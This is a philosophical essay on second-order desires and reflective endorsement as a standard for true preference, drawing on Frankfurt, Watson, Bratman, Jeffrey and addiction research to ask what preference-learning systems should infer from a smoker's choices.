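# Second-order desires and reflective endorsement as the standard for true preference

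## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. For example, a smoker may wish not to crave cigarettes. Philosophers use second-order desires to distinguish the wants a person approves of from those that merely move the person to act. The distinction now also matters to engineers who build software that infers what users want from what they do. One proposal is that such software should serve the desires a person approves of after considering them. This approval is called reflective endorsement, and the endorsement standard is the claim that a person's true preferences are the ones they endorse on reflection.

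Three people each smoke fifteen cigarettes a day. One hates the habit. Another likes being a smoker and would turn down a pill that made quitting easy. The third has never thought about it. All three order the same brand at the same intervals through the same shopping assistant. The assistant is a learner, meaning any system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour or words in order to act on it. Because it sees only their orders, it has to treat all three alike.

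### From choices to preferences

The practice of inferring what people want from their choices comes from economics. Economists once took utility to mean pleasure, and supposed that people decide by comparing amounts of it. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts, and that economists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to states of mind, though most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). They did keep the notion of a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from a person's choices on the assumption that people choose what they want. A shopper who could have afforded fruit but bought cigarettes has revealed a preference for cigarettes. A utility function assigns numbers to such a ranking, with a higher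 number for the option the person prefers, and these numbers need not measure pleasure.

Preference learning runs this reasoning on a computer. The learner looks for a utility function that would make the recorded choices likely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, which allows for some randomness in what people do:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

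The chance that a person makes choice c rises with its expected utility, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Suppose each smoker has a cigarette within reach twenty times a day and lights up fifteen of those times, so the odds of smoking are three to one. With β set at 1, the learner's estimate for all three smokers is that smoking has a higher utility than abstaining by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 units. The β term allows for random mistakes, but the reluctant smoker's mistakes are not random. An engineer could add a bias model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what they value, but the choices alone are not enough to derive one.

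Versions of this method are common in artificial intelligence. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has people pick the better of two answers and fits a model to their choices. Many recommender systems assume that users find whatever they engage with rewarding. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% did not define values. They gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known works on training models on human preferences, so the sample probably leans towards papers that treat preferences this way.

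There is also a good argument for relying on behaviour, which is that people are bad at describing what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given thirteen past choices correctly predicted 74% of a person's new choices, compared with 71% for an agent given the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. But the experiment tests both methods against the person's next choice. The reluctant smoker might well write "stop buying me cigarettes", and by that test the instruction would score badly because the person will smoke again tomorrow.

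*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general complaint that revealed preferences mix a person's values with impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and offer no way to separate them. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or family pressure. A strict follower of the 1938 proposal could reply that a preference is just a pattern of choice, so the three smokers have the same preference. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the opposite view, that preferences are real states of mind which science infers from behaviour, much as it infers electrons from their effects. The endorsement standard needs something like that view. The reluctant smoker's complaint makes sense, and it could not if wanting were nothing more than choosing.

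### Wanting, liking and endorsing

The word "want" covers several attitudes. Wanting in the narrow sense is the pull towards doing or having something. Liking is the pleasure of doing or having it. Endorsing is approving of that pull after thinking about it. Each of the smokers wants cigarettes and may or may not like them much, but only the contented smoker endorses wanting them.

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that in addiction, how much a person wants a drug can differ from how much they like it. Like most of their colleagues, they at first believed that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do, and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can gauge a rat's liking without waiting for it to seek food. Drugs that block dopamine left the lip-licking unchanged. Rats that had lost 98 to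 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate or drank on their own, yet reacted normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, the animals pursued food harder but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

Drawing on this and related findings, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that repeated drug use can change the dopamine system. In vulnerable people, the system comes to react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a lighter or a familiar street corner. The change can last for years. In their account, this system drives wanting rather than pleasure, so craving grows even if enjoyment does not.

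In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed "high and stable". Up to 45% of patients with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, some of which turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating.

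The drinkers' steady enjoyment limits the conclusions that follow. Critics had objected that addicts mostly go on liking their drugs, and Robinson and Berridge agree, seeing little evidence that liking usually declines. Someone who smokes fifteen cigarettes a day may therefore really enjoy them, but the number is poor evidence of how much, since the craving can double while the pleasure stays the same.

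Data from smokers point the same way, though weakly. File, Petro and colleagues (2024), in *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking*, asked 123 current smokers to imagine holding a cigarette, rate how good they would feel, and estimate the willpower they would need to abstain, which the researchers used as a measure of wanting. The gap between wanting and liking was larger in people with higher nicotine dependence, with a correlation of 0.28. Some of this correlation may arise because the dependence test also covers the compulsion to smoke.

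Some researchers have concluded that incentive-sensitization theory fits cocaine but not opioids, because in one brain-scanning study a heroin injection gave users a euphoric high without any measurable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the subjects were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day before, when tolerance can hide sensitization. They add that the scans are insensitive, since a change of 8 or 9% in the signal, which another group found with morphine, may reflect a fivefold rise in dopamine. They admit that there is little human evidence. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) argues that the theory explains why motivation rises but does little to explain why the processes that should restrain it fail.

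These disputes are about the mechanism, and the designer of a learning system can leave them open because neither makes heavy use a good measure of enjoyment. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, raises a more relevant challenge. It treats the split between wanting and liking as atypical, found often when dopamine is artificially altered or in conditions such as stimulant addiction. If that is right, a record of someone's choices of bread and apples is still fair evidence of what they enjoy, but the inference fails for cravings, where a mistake does the most damage.

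Heavy use is even weaker evidence for hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for a person in themselves. Inferring hedonism from a smoker's orders would require showing that smokers smoke for pleasure, that people pursue nothing else, and that whatever people pursue is what is good for them. The laboratory findings cast doubt on the first claim, and purchase records could not establish the other two. Hedonism might still be true on other grounds. If so, a learner built to serve it would have a reason to bypass cigarettes, friends and music in favour of wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward signals directly instead of through the things that normally cause them. Behaviour can mislead even here, because an animal may work for a signal that gives it little pleasure. Rodents will work for direct stimulation of neurons in part of the striatum, a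 region involved in movement and motivation, and on Robinson and Berridge's account they could keep doing so because they want the signal, even if they hardly enjoy it.

### What a learner should do for each smoker

The two main alternatives to the endorsement standard are to go by what people choose and to go by what pleases them. These lead to different recommendations for the smokers.

| | Count what they choose | Count what pleases them | Count what they endorse |
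|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant smoker | Keep supplying cigarettes | Supply them if the pleasure outweighs the distress and illness | Help them stop |
| Contented smoker | Keep supplying cigarettes | The same test | Keep supplying cigarettes |
| Unreflective smoker | Keep supplying cigarettes | The same test | No answer yet: ask, or estimate what they would approve of |

Counting choices has the advantage of using data the learner already has. Counting pleasure requires some measure of enjoyment, and it could easily recommend cigarettes for the reluctant smoker, if they taste good enough, or a cure for the contented one. Only the endorsement standard makes the smoker's own attitude to the habit decisive. This makes it harder to apply to the unreflective smoker, who has no such attitude. Endorsement is "actual" when a person has considered the desire and approved of it, and "idealized" when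 they would do so under better conditions. Only idealized endorsement is available for the unreflective smoker.

Mistaking a reluctant smoker for a contented one can do harm, and so can the reverse. Suppose a learner must decide whether to restock a person's cigarettes without knowing which kind of smoker the person is. Let p be the probability that the person rejects the craving, F the harm of feeding a craving the person rejects, and W the harm of withholding something the person values. Restocking is the better choice when pF is less than (1 − p)W, or when p is below one half if the two harms are equal. The learner cannot determine p, F or W from the record of orders alone.

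The harm of feeding the craving can compound. If cues trigger wanting, a well-timed reminder to reorder can trigger it too, and the resulting order is recorded as further evidence that the person wants cigarettes. Edelman and colleagues see this in social media feeds that are designed for engagement and trap people in compulsive scrolling at the expense of their deeper goals. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue more broadly that systems that adapt to people's preferences also help to form them, so a system learning those preferences cannot treat them as fixed.

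Withholding cigarettes from a contented smoker does harm too, because it takes away a pleasure and the smoker's control over a part of life that was theirs to run. Heavy use is also an unreliable sign of compulsion. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. A learner that treated every intense, repeated activity as a compulsion would also keep a cellist from practising four hours a day. Protest doesn't distinguish reluctant smokers from contented ones either, because a reluctant smoker with a craving will complain just as loudly about the missing cigarettes.

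### Three questions in one vocabulary

A claim about what someone "really wants" can be about whether they act freely, what is good for them, or what a learner should aim at. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Aristotle reserved the word "compulsion" for cases like being carried off by a wind, where the person contributes nothing. Addiction is rarely like that, since people with addictions often hold out for a while, respond to incentives and choose when to use. Robinson and Berridge propose a different notion, motivational compulsion, which works through choice by distorting it. A reluctant smoker who gives in to the fortieth temptation of the day has made a choice, but in a sense the craving still prevailed. Whether the smoker acted freely is a question about control, which can be answered without knowing whether the cigarette did any harm.

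Satisfying a preference does not always benefit the person who has it. The contented smoker may act as freely as anyone and still get lung cancer. People's choices also express concern for others, views about justice and loyalty to traditions, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether one notion of preference can be tied closely to both choice and welfare. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman likewise rejects defining preferences by choices or welfare by preferences, but he defends most of economists' use of preferences to explain what people do.

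What a learner should aim for also depends on its job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should answer to standards suited to their social role and negotiated among the people affected, not simply to a user's preferences. On this view, a grocery service might rightly deliver the cigarettes that the reluctant smoker orders, because overruling customers is not part of a grocer's role. An app that the same person installed to quit smoking should not deliver them, even though the smoker, the craving and the record are the same. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher whose three addicts resemble the three smokers, was writing about persons and the freedom of the will. Turning his distinction into a theory of well-being or a design goal for software requires a further argument.

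## Desires about desires and their authority

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt asked what makes someone a person. Having desires can't be enough, because animals have them too, and even choosing and deliberating may not be unique to people. He answered that persons care about which of their desires they act on. Gary Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will*, with his own 1975 critique of it and a related essay by Charles Taylor.

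### Frankfurt's theory of the will

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. Frankfurt calls such a desire the person's will when it moves them all the way to action. The will in this sense differs from an intention. A smoker may firmly intend to get through the afternoon without a cigarette and still light one, in which case the craving was their will.

A person can have a second-order desire for a craving without wanting to act on the craving. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to have their craving himself, because he thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like. He wants to feel drawn towards taking the drug, not just to have the sensations that come with a craving. But he does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. Giving him the drug would satisfy nothing that he wants. His wish for the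 craving also does not show that he already has any desire for the drug.

A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what drives him must already have that desire, because he could hardly want a desire he lacked to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls what this man has a second-order volition, meaning a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. The physician, by contrast, has no such volition in favour of his craving. Frankfurt builds his theory on volitions alone because only they are preferences about what the person's will should be. He calls a creature without any a wanton and does not count it as a person, though he admits in a footnote that this is "somewhat arbitrary" for a creature that has other second-order desires.

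A wanton does not care which of its desires prevails. It can still reason well about how to get what it wants, and it can put off one desire to satisfy another. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and he thinks adults can be wanton some of the time.

He then describes three drug addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition for the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. He can therefore say that a force not his own moves him to take the drug against his will, even though the craving is one of his own desires.

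The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. Whichever he acts on, the other will go unsatisfied. But he does not care which one he acts on, either because he cannot reflect on his desires or because it never occurs to him to do so. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

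Frankfurt uses these cases to explain freedom of the will. Freedom of action is, roughly, being free to do what one wants to do. By analogy, freedom of the will is being free to have the will one wants. A person can have either without the other. An animal may be free to run wherever it likes, but it has no view about its own will. Someone who has unknowingly lost the power to act may still form their will as freely as before.

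On this account none of the three addicts has a free will. The unwilling addict's will is not the one he wants, and the wanton addict lacks free will by default. The willing addict has the will he wants, but he would have it whether he wanted it or not. Even so, Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because the craving moves him for two reasons: he is addicted, and he wants it to move him. He may be responsible even if someone else deliberately made him an addict. In that case he and the other person could both be fully responsible, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light can each be fully responsible for turning it on.

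The reluctant smoker resembles the unwilling addict and the contented smoker resembles the willing one, except that most real cravings can be resisted. The unreflective smoker is less like the wanton. Frankfurt says that people need not form second-order volitions deliberately. Some people, for example, want to be kind and are moved by kindness without any forethought. Likewise, a smoker who has never thought about the habit may have an attitude to it that would come out as soon as a child asked about it, whereas a wanton would have none. A learner therefore can't conclude that a person has no view of a desire just because it has no record of one.

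### From freedom to true preference

Nothing so far implies that the unwilling addict's second-order volition is wise, or that people who want to help him should follow it. In a footnote, Frankfurt says that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions and may give no serious thought to what is at stake. Second-order volitions also need not express a moral view. They are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and a person can form them on any basis. A teenager who has started to crave cigarettes, and who wants to act on the craving because an admired cousin smokes, has a second-order volition under this definition.

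The endorsement standard therefore requires reflection, which Frankfurt's definition does not. It also needs a reason why a person's approval should settle which of their preferences others ought to serve. Later philosophers have tried to explain why a person's approval has this authority, for example David Lewis in his account of value as what people would desire to desire, but Frankfurt's 1971 essay does not attempt it.

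One such argument holds that someone acting on another person's behalf should serve the desires that person regards as their own, not every desire they happen to have. The unwilling addict disowns his craving, so someone acting for him should not feed it. The first premise fits a personal assistant better than a doctor, who may have to put the patient's health first. The argument also assumes that a second-order volition is enough to settle whether a desire is someone's own.

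An example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, challenges this assumption. A car salesman makes himself like his dealership's useless accessories to help him sell them. After he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. The salesman remembers how he came to like them and chooses not to act on the preference. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire, because it lacked the connections to the salesman's other commitments that real preferences have. A defender of second-order volitions could answer that the salesman stopped endorsing the preference when he stopped needing it. But it would be strange to say that, even while he had the job, he truly wanted a car full of useless accessories. He approved of wanting them because it was useful, much as the physician hoped to benefit from a craving, so whether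 approval shows what someone truly prefers depends partly on why they approve.

### One more desire among the rest

Watson's deeper objection is that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict adds more desires without giving any of them special status. The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to refrain, and a desire that the desire to refrain should prevail. If the last of these is simply another desire, it only adds to the motivation to refrain, and the craving might still be stronger than both together. The addict might not even care about it, since a person can be a wanton with respect to their second-order desires, having them but not caring which prevails.

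Adding a third-order desire to support a second-order one does not help, because the third-order desire's authority is also in question. If each level gets its authority only from the level above, no level has any. People do have third-order desires. A smoker might want to quit, suspect that the wish is left over from a puritanical upbringing, and want to be rid of it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives a more ordinary case. People have preferences about whether their long-term goals should win out over short-term pleasure, and about how much to sacrifice for them. They may also want those preferences to be consistent with one another. This desire for consistency is third-order.

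Frankfurt anticipated the regress and argued that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily, because a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work can properly refuse the question of whether they want to want this, because they have already decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this reply either lame or self-defeating. If being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is still arbitrary. If it means something more, the desire gets its standing from that additional element and not from the higher-order desires. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as giving up smoking, without first forming any desire about their desires.

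Frankfurt returned to the problem in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared the decision to checking a sum. A person who is confident that further checks would give the same result can stop without being arbitrary. The comparison shows how it can be reasonable to stop reflecting, but a sum has a correct answer for the checks to find, and Frankfurt's theory does not supply one for desires. The smoker who is sure that more thought would make no difference has learned only that the endorsement is stable, and the teenager with the admired cousin might be just as sure.

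In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt added that a person identifies with a desire when they endorse it and are satisfied with the endorsement. Satisfaction here is the absence of restlessness or any inclination to change things. This ends the regress because an absence, unlike a further attitude, needs no endorsement. Michael Bratman objected, in "Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason" (1996), that depression or exhaustion can produce the same absence. For example, a smoker who has failed to quit nine times may have no inclination left to change anything. Frankfurt required the satisfaction to come from the person's appreciation of their own condition, which would exclude some of these cases. But then the endorsement gets its authority from that appreciation, and he says little about what makes the appreciation good or bad.

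*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a proposal from economics for stopping the regress. In 2001, David George proposed judging changes in people's preferences by their second-order preferences. He argued that most changes are to first-order preferences, and that they can be judged this way as long as the second-order preferences don't change too. If an advertisement revives a former smoker's craving but leaves intact the wish not to have it, that wish counts against the advertisement. This gives an observer a useful fixed standard, but it doesn't explain why the wish should carry more weight than the craving. It also fails for the most effective advertising, which makes people want the product and feel good about wanting it.

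### Values, worth and policies

Watson's own solution is that a motive's authority depends on its source. Following Plato, he distinguishes valuing something, which involves judging it good, from merely desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while placing no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

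This can also be true of lasting desires. Watson contrasts a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life with one who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man sees some good in sex and loses something by giving it up, while the second thinks he loses nothing. Reluctant smokers may differ in the same way. One misses the pleasure of a cigarette after dinner but thinks the harm outweighs it, and another sees no more good in smoking than in scratching a rash. Both want to stop, but a learner designed to compensate them for what they gave up would need to compensate only the one who misses it.

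Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. People usually ask first what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. The judgement that it would be better to stop smoking gives a person a reason to stop, and for the same reason they want the craving not to move them to smoke. So the second-order volition follows from the judgement and takes its authority from it.

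This does explain authority. A person can reject one of their values only by appealing to others they still hold. Someone who rejected all of them at once would have nothing left to appeal to. A person can disown a second-order desire without this difficulty, as the smoker with the puritanical upbringing shows.

The account is harder to apply than it looks, mostly for reasons Watson himself gives. Values and appetites don't always conflict, since people value food and sex partly because they have appetites for them. He remarks that to someone who has never craved tobacco, nothing could be more incomprehensible than finishing a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. He also warns that a desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts. A smoker may sincerely say at eleven at night that the cigarette is worth it and disagree at breakfast. Attitudes left over from a person's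 upbringing can also be mistaken for values. A person may feel guilty about divorce and call it wicked, yet on consideration see nothing wrong with it. A learner that took every self-reproach as a value would mistake many of these inherited attitudes for the person's own values.

*Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar difficulty. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) The post asks how to tell someone who would really prefer not to prefer smoking from someone who only believes that it is good to think smoking is bad. It suggests asking whether smoking actually is bad. That might well be the right question, but the answer would be about smoking and would not show which of the two people one was dealing with.

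Watson raises two further problems. In his introduction to *Free Will*, he asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, conditioned to be content, might have second-order volitions in perfect order. He admits in a note that the point applies equally to his own theory. Later, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he also concedes that people sometimes fully embrace a course of action that they don't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling. The contented smoker may be like this, and might readily agree that smoking has no place in a good and defensible life while buying another packet without any inner conflict.

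Taylor offers another account of how one desire can rank above another. In weak evaluation, an option counts as good simply because a person wants it, and they weigh options by how much they want them. Someone who is hungry but also wants to swim may put off lunch so as to enjoy both. In strong evaluation, the person classes the desires themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, integrated or fragmented. Someone might resist the urge to run away because running would be cowardly, rather than to make room for another pleasure. Giving in would conflict with the kind of person they aspire to be, and no change of circumstances could remove that conflict.

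Taylor's main example is an addiction to overeating. The overeater may see the struggle as one between dignity and degradation, while a friend may urge them to see it as a matter of cholesterol, weight and being able to climb stairs. Taylor thinks it makes sense to ask which description is more faithful to reality. The talk of degradation might express a childhood fear of losing a parent's love. Or the friend's talk of quantities might be an illusion, caused by a failure of moral nerve.

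Strong evaluation clearly answers Watson's complaint about extra contenders, because calling a desire base does not add another desire. However, if strong evaluations can be wrong, a person's making one does not settle the matter, and a standard built on them would have to follow the correct evaluation even where the person disagreed. Such a standard would also be too narrow by itself. Many people quit smoking because they want to be able to run for a bus and see their grandchildren grow up, and their wish to quit counts even if they don't think cigarettes are beneath them.

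Bratman's proposal depends less on judgements of worth. In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), he argues that the attitudes with authority are self-governing policies, which are general commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. A smoker might have a policy of giving the craving no weight. The smoker still feels it, and may give in, but does not treat it as a reason to go to the shop. A policy is about desires, so the theory keeps Frankfurt's hierarchy. But a policy is more than a desire, because it lasts, it covers many occasions, and the person relies on it in making other plans.

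Bratman argues that self-governing policies get their authority from helping to hold a person's life together over time. He draws on the idea, which goes back to John Locke, that someone remains the same person through a web of psychological connections, such as remembering what they did and carrying out what they intended. Because self-governing policies help to maintain these connections, a person governs a decision guided by such a policy in a way that they do not govern one guided by a passing craving. Bratman also requires that the policy not conflict with the person's other policies, which is his version of Frankfurt's satisfaction. The theory can handle cases where judgements of value do not settle the choice, as when someone commits to one of two equally good careers. It can also handle the laughing smoker, who can have a policy of enjoying cigarettes without thinking it the best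 way to live.

But a policy can organize a person's life and still be a bad one. Suppose a man resolved at nineteen never to turn down a cigarette and has planned his evenings around that policy for forty years. Bratman explains why the policy is the man's own, which is what a theory of self-government should explain, but it doesn't follow that keeping to it is good for him. A learner that always deferred to people's policies would have to resist some of the changes of heart they are most grateful for.

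Watson, Taylor and Bratman explain why some attitudes should outrank others, whereas decisiveness, satisfaction and George's fixed point only explain where to stop asking. Besides the order of a desire, Watson appeals to a judgement about what is good, Taylor to a classification by worth, and Bratman to a commitment that organizes a life. A learner that found a person's highest-order desire would therefore also need to know whether the person judges, ranks or plans by it.

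### Preferences among preferences

Decision theorists have tried to formalize conflicts between first-order and second-order preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, going back to David Hume, that a preference that does not depend on other preferences can be rationally criticized only if it is inconsistent with them. Second-order preferences provide further grounds for criticism from within the person's own attitudes. A smoker's preference for smoking may be consistent with their other first-order preferences but conflict with a preference not to have it.

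Richard Jeffrey gave this a formal treatment in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). In his theory people prefer the truth of one proposition to the truth of another. *Decision*, a chapter in which Jeffrey later summarized the theory, defines the desirability of a proposition A as the utility a person expects if A is true:

des A = E(u | A)

A person prefers A to B when A is more desirable to them than B, even if they can do nothing about either. They can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, and likewise prefer waking up tomorrow with a taste for abstinence to waking up with a taste for cigarettes.

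A smoker thinking about tomorrow might prefer either of two things and do either of two things, which makes four possibilities. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tomorrow the smoker | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking and smokes | 0.6 | 6 |
| Prefers smoking and abstains | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prefers abstaining and smokes | 0.1 | −1 |
| Prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.1 | 12 |

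The desirability of each proposition is the average utility of the rows in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities:

- des(smoke) = (0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × −1) / 0.7 = 5
- des(abstain) = (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 12) / 0.3 = 4
- des(prefer smoking) = (0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = 4.5
- des(prefer abstaining) = (0.1 × −1 + 0.1 × 12) / 0.2 = 5.5

A smoker might prefer smoking to abstaining, rating them 5 and 4, but would rather prefer abstaining than prefer smoking, rating those preferences 5.5 and 4.5. These rankings are consistent because they compare different propositions. The smoker expects a craving tomorrow and would be miserable abstaining with one, but abstaining without a craving would be the best outcome.

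The table also shows that an effective treatment for the craving would serve this smoker's second-order preference, but hiding the cigarettes would not. If a helper makes sure that the smoker abstains without changing the preferences, the expected utility is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. If the helper makes sure that the smoker smokes, it is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × −1 = 4.6.

The smoker in the table wants to be rid of the craving but wants it satisfied as long as it lasts, whereas Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants not to act on it even while it lasts. One could try to represent the addict by raising the utility of abstaining with a craving from 0 to 8, but this raises the desirability of abstaining to about 9.3, well above that of smoking, so the model no longer contains a preference for smoking. The conflict is then between what the person prefers and what they do, rather than among their preferences.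 Jeffrey's method therefore captures a second-order desire more easily than a second-order volition.

Amartya Sen approached the subject through moral commitment. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he objected to economists' habit of using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare and choices. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen credited John Harsanyi with separating people's ethical preferences from their subjective ones, but pointed out that this gives no basis for choosing between them when they conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves, mainly to express moral judgements, though he noted that this could also express a wish to enjoy smoking less, for example.

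A ranking of whole rankings can carry more information than a single comparison. Suppose a smoker most prefers smoking daily, then smoking only at parties, then never smoking. The smoker would most like to have the reverse ranking, but would settle for one that puts parties first, never second and daily last. A learner with this information can infer that the smoker would welcome a partial change in tastes, which it couldn't infer just from the fact that the smoker wants to prefer never smoking to smoking daily.

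*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) deals with this gap. (AGM is a standard theory of how to revise beliefs, named after its three inventors' initials.) If the smoker comes to rank never above daily, the smoker has to give up at least one of two old comparisons, either daily above parties or parties above never. Giving up the first produces the order parties, never, daily. Giving up the second produces never, daily, parties, which might suit someone who finds smoking a little harder than not smoking. The paper proposes that people have preferences over the comparisons themselves, and that these preferences determine which comparisons they keep.

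Neither Jeffrey nor Sen shows that the higher ranking should take priority. Their models only describe the conflict, and they may not describe it correctly. Watson's question about authority therefore still applies to them.

### Must a rational person prefer the preferences they have?

In "Rationality and Second-Order Preferences" (*Noûs*, 2018), Alejandro Pérez Carballo argues that Jeffrey's model of the unwilling addict fails. He maintains that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If he is right, the addict can't rationally prefer not to have her preferences, and her estrangement from the craving must consist in something else.

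A simple argument of this type needs only Jeffrey's definition. Suppose that a smoker cares only about what they do tomorrow. Smoking has utility s and abstaining has utility a, whatever the smoker happens to prefer at the time. Then:

des(prefer smoking) − des(prefer abstaining) = (s − a) × (P(smoke | prefer smoking) − P(smoke | prefer abstaining))

If the smoker now prefers smoking, s − a is positive. If people are more likely to do what they prefer, the difference between the probabilities is positive too. The product is then positive, so the smoker prefers to prefer smoking. With the probabilities in the table, and utilities of 5 for smoking and 4 for abstaining, the product is 1 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.25. Intuitively, anyone who thinks smoking is the better option will want their future self to choose it, and a preference for abstaining would make that less likely.

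This version of the argument assumes that preferences make a difference to action, that the person values preferences only for the actions they lead to, and that the person judges actions and preferences by the same utilities. The first assumption is hard to give up, since making a difference to action is nearly part of what a preference is. Frankfurt's addicts would be a challenge to it, though, because their cravings move them regardless of what they prefer.

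The smoker in the table is an exception because they care about the preference as well as the action. Abstaining is worth 12 to them without a craving and 0 with one. This is an understandable way to feel. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, models people who value the act of choosing itself. They may value willingly giving up one thing for another, over and above getting it. In Ji's model, a second-order preference consists of an ideal ranking of outcomes and a rule that picks the option in each set against which to assess the choice. Someone who doesn't smoke at a party, despite having a full packet in their pocket, has turned down a cigarette, while someone who doesn't smoke on a long flight may have had nothing to turn down.

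*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) extends the idea to an evaluator who considers what choices reveal about the chooser's preferences. The paper opens with a wife who is upset about undone dishes. When her husband asks why she didn't tell him to do them, she replies that he should want to. Clean dishes alone would not satisfy her, just as having no cigarettes in the cupboard may not satisfy the reluctant smoker who still wants one.

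Watson's theory rejects the assumption of a single set of utilities. If valuing and desiring are different sources of motivation, a person can judge the craving by their values while the craving supplies the motive to smoke. No single utility function represents both, so the equation does not apply. This may better describe the unwilling addict, who smokes while thinking it the worse option, rather than thinking it the better option and regretting that judgment.

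Suppose a learner stores one utility function over outcomes such as smoking and abstaining, fits it to a person's choices, and then uses it to infer which preferences the person would like to have. On the assumptions above, it will infer that every smoker endorses smoking, including the reluctant one. More data would not help, because the answer follows from the form of the model. To allow a different answer, the learner would have to let utilities depend on what the person wants as well as on what happens, or record the person's values and policies separately from the desires that explain their behaviour. The reluctant smoker may need both, because wanting a cure for the craving is different from wanting the shopping assistant to refuse tonight's order.

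## What a person would endorse with better information and more thought

People's actual approval of their desires can be a poor guide to what they want. A contented smoker may like smoking because it steadies the nerves, not realizing that each cigarette mostly relieves the craving left by the last one. A reluctant smoker may have renounced the habit during a coughing fit and feel differently a few hours later. An unreflective smoker has no view of the habit. For reasons like these, many theorists look instead to what people would endorse if they knew more and thought better.

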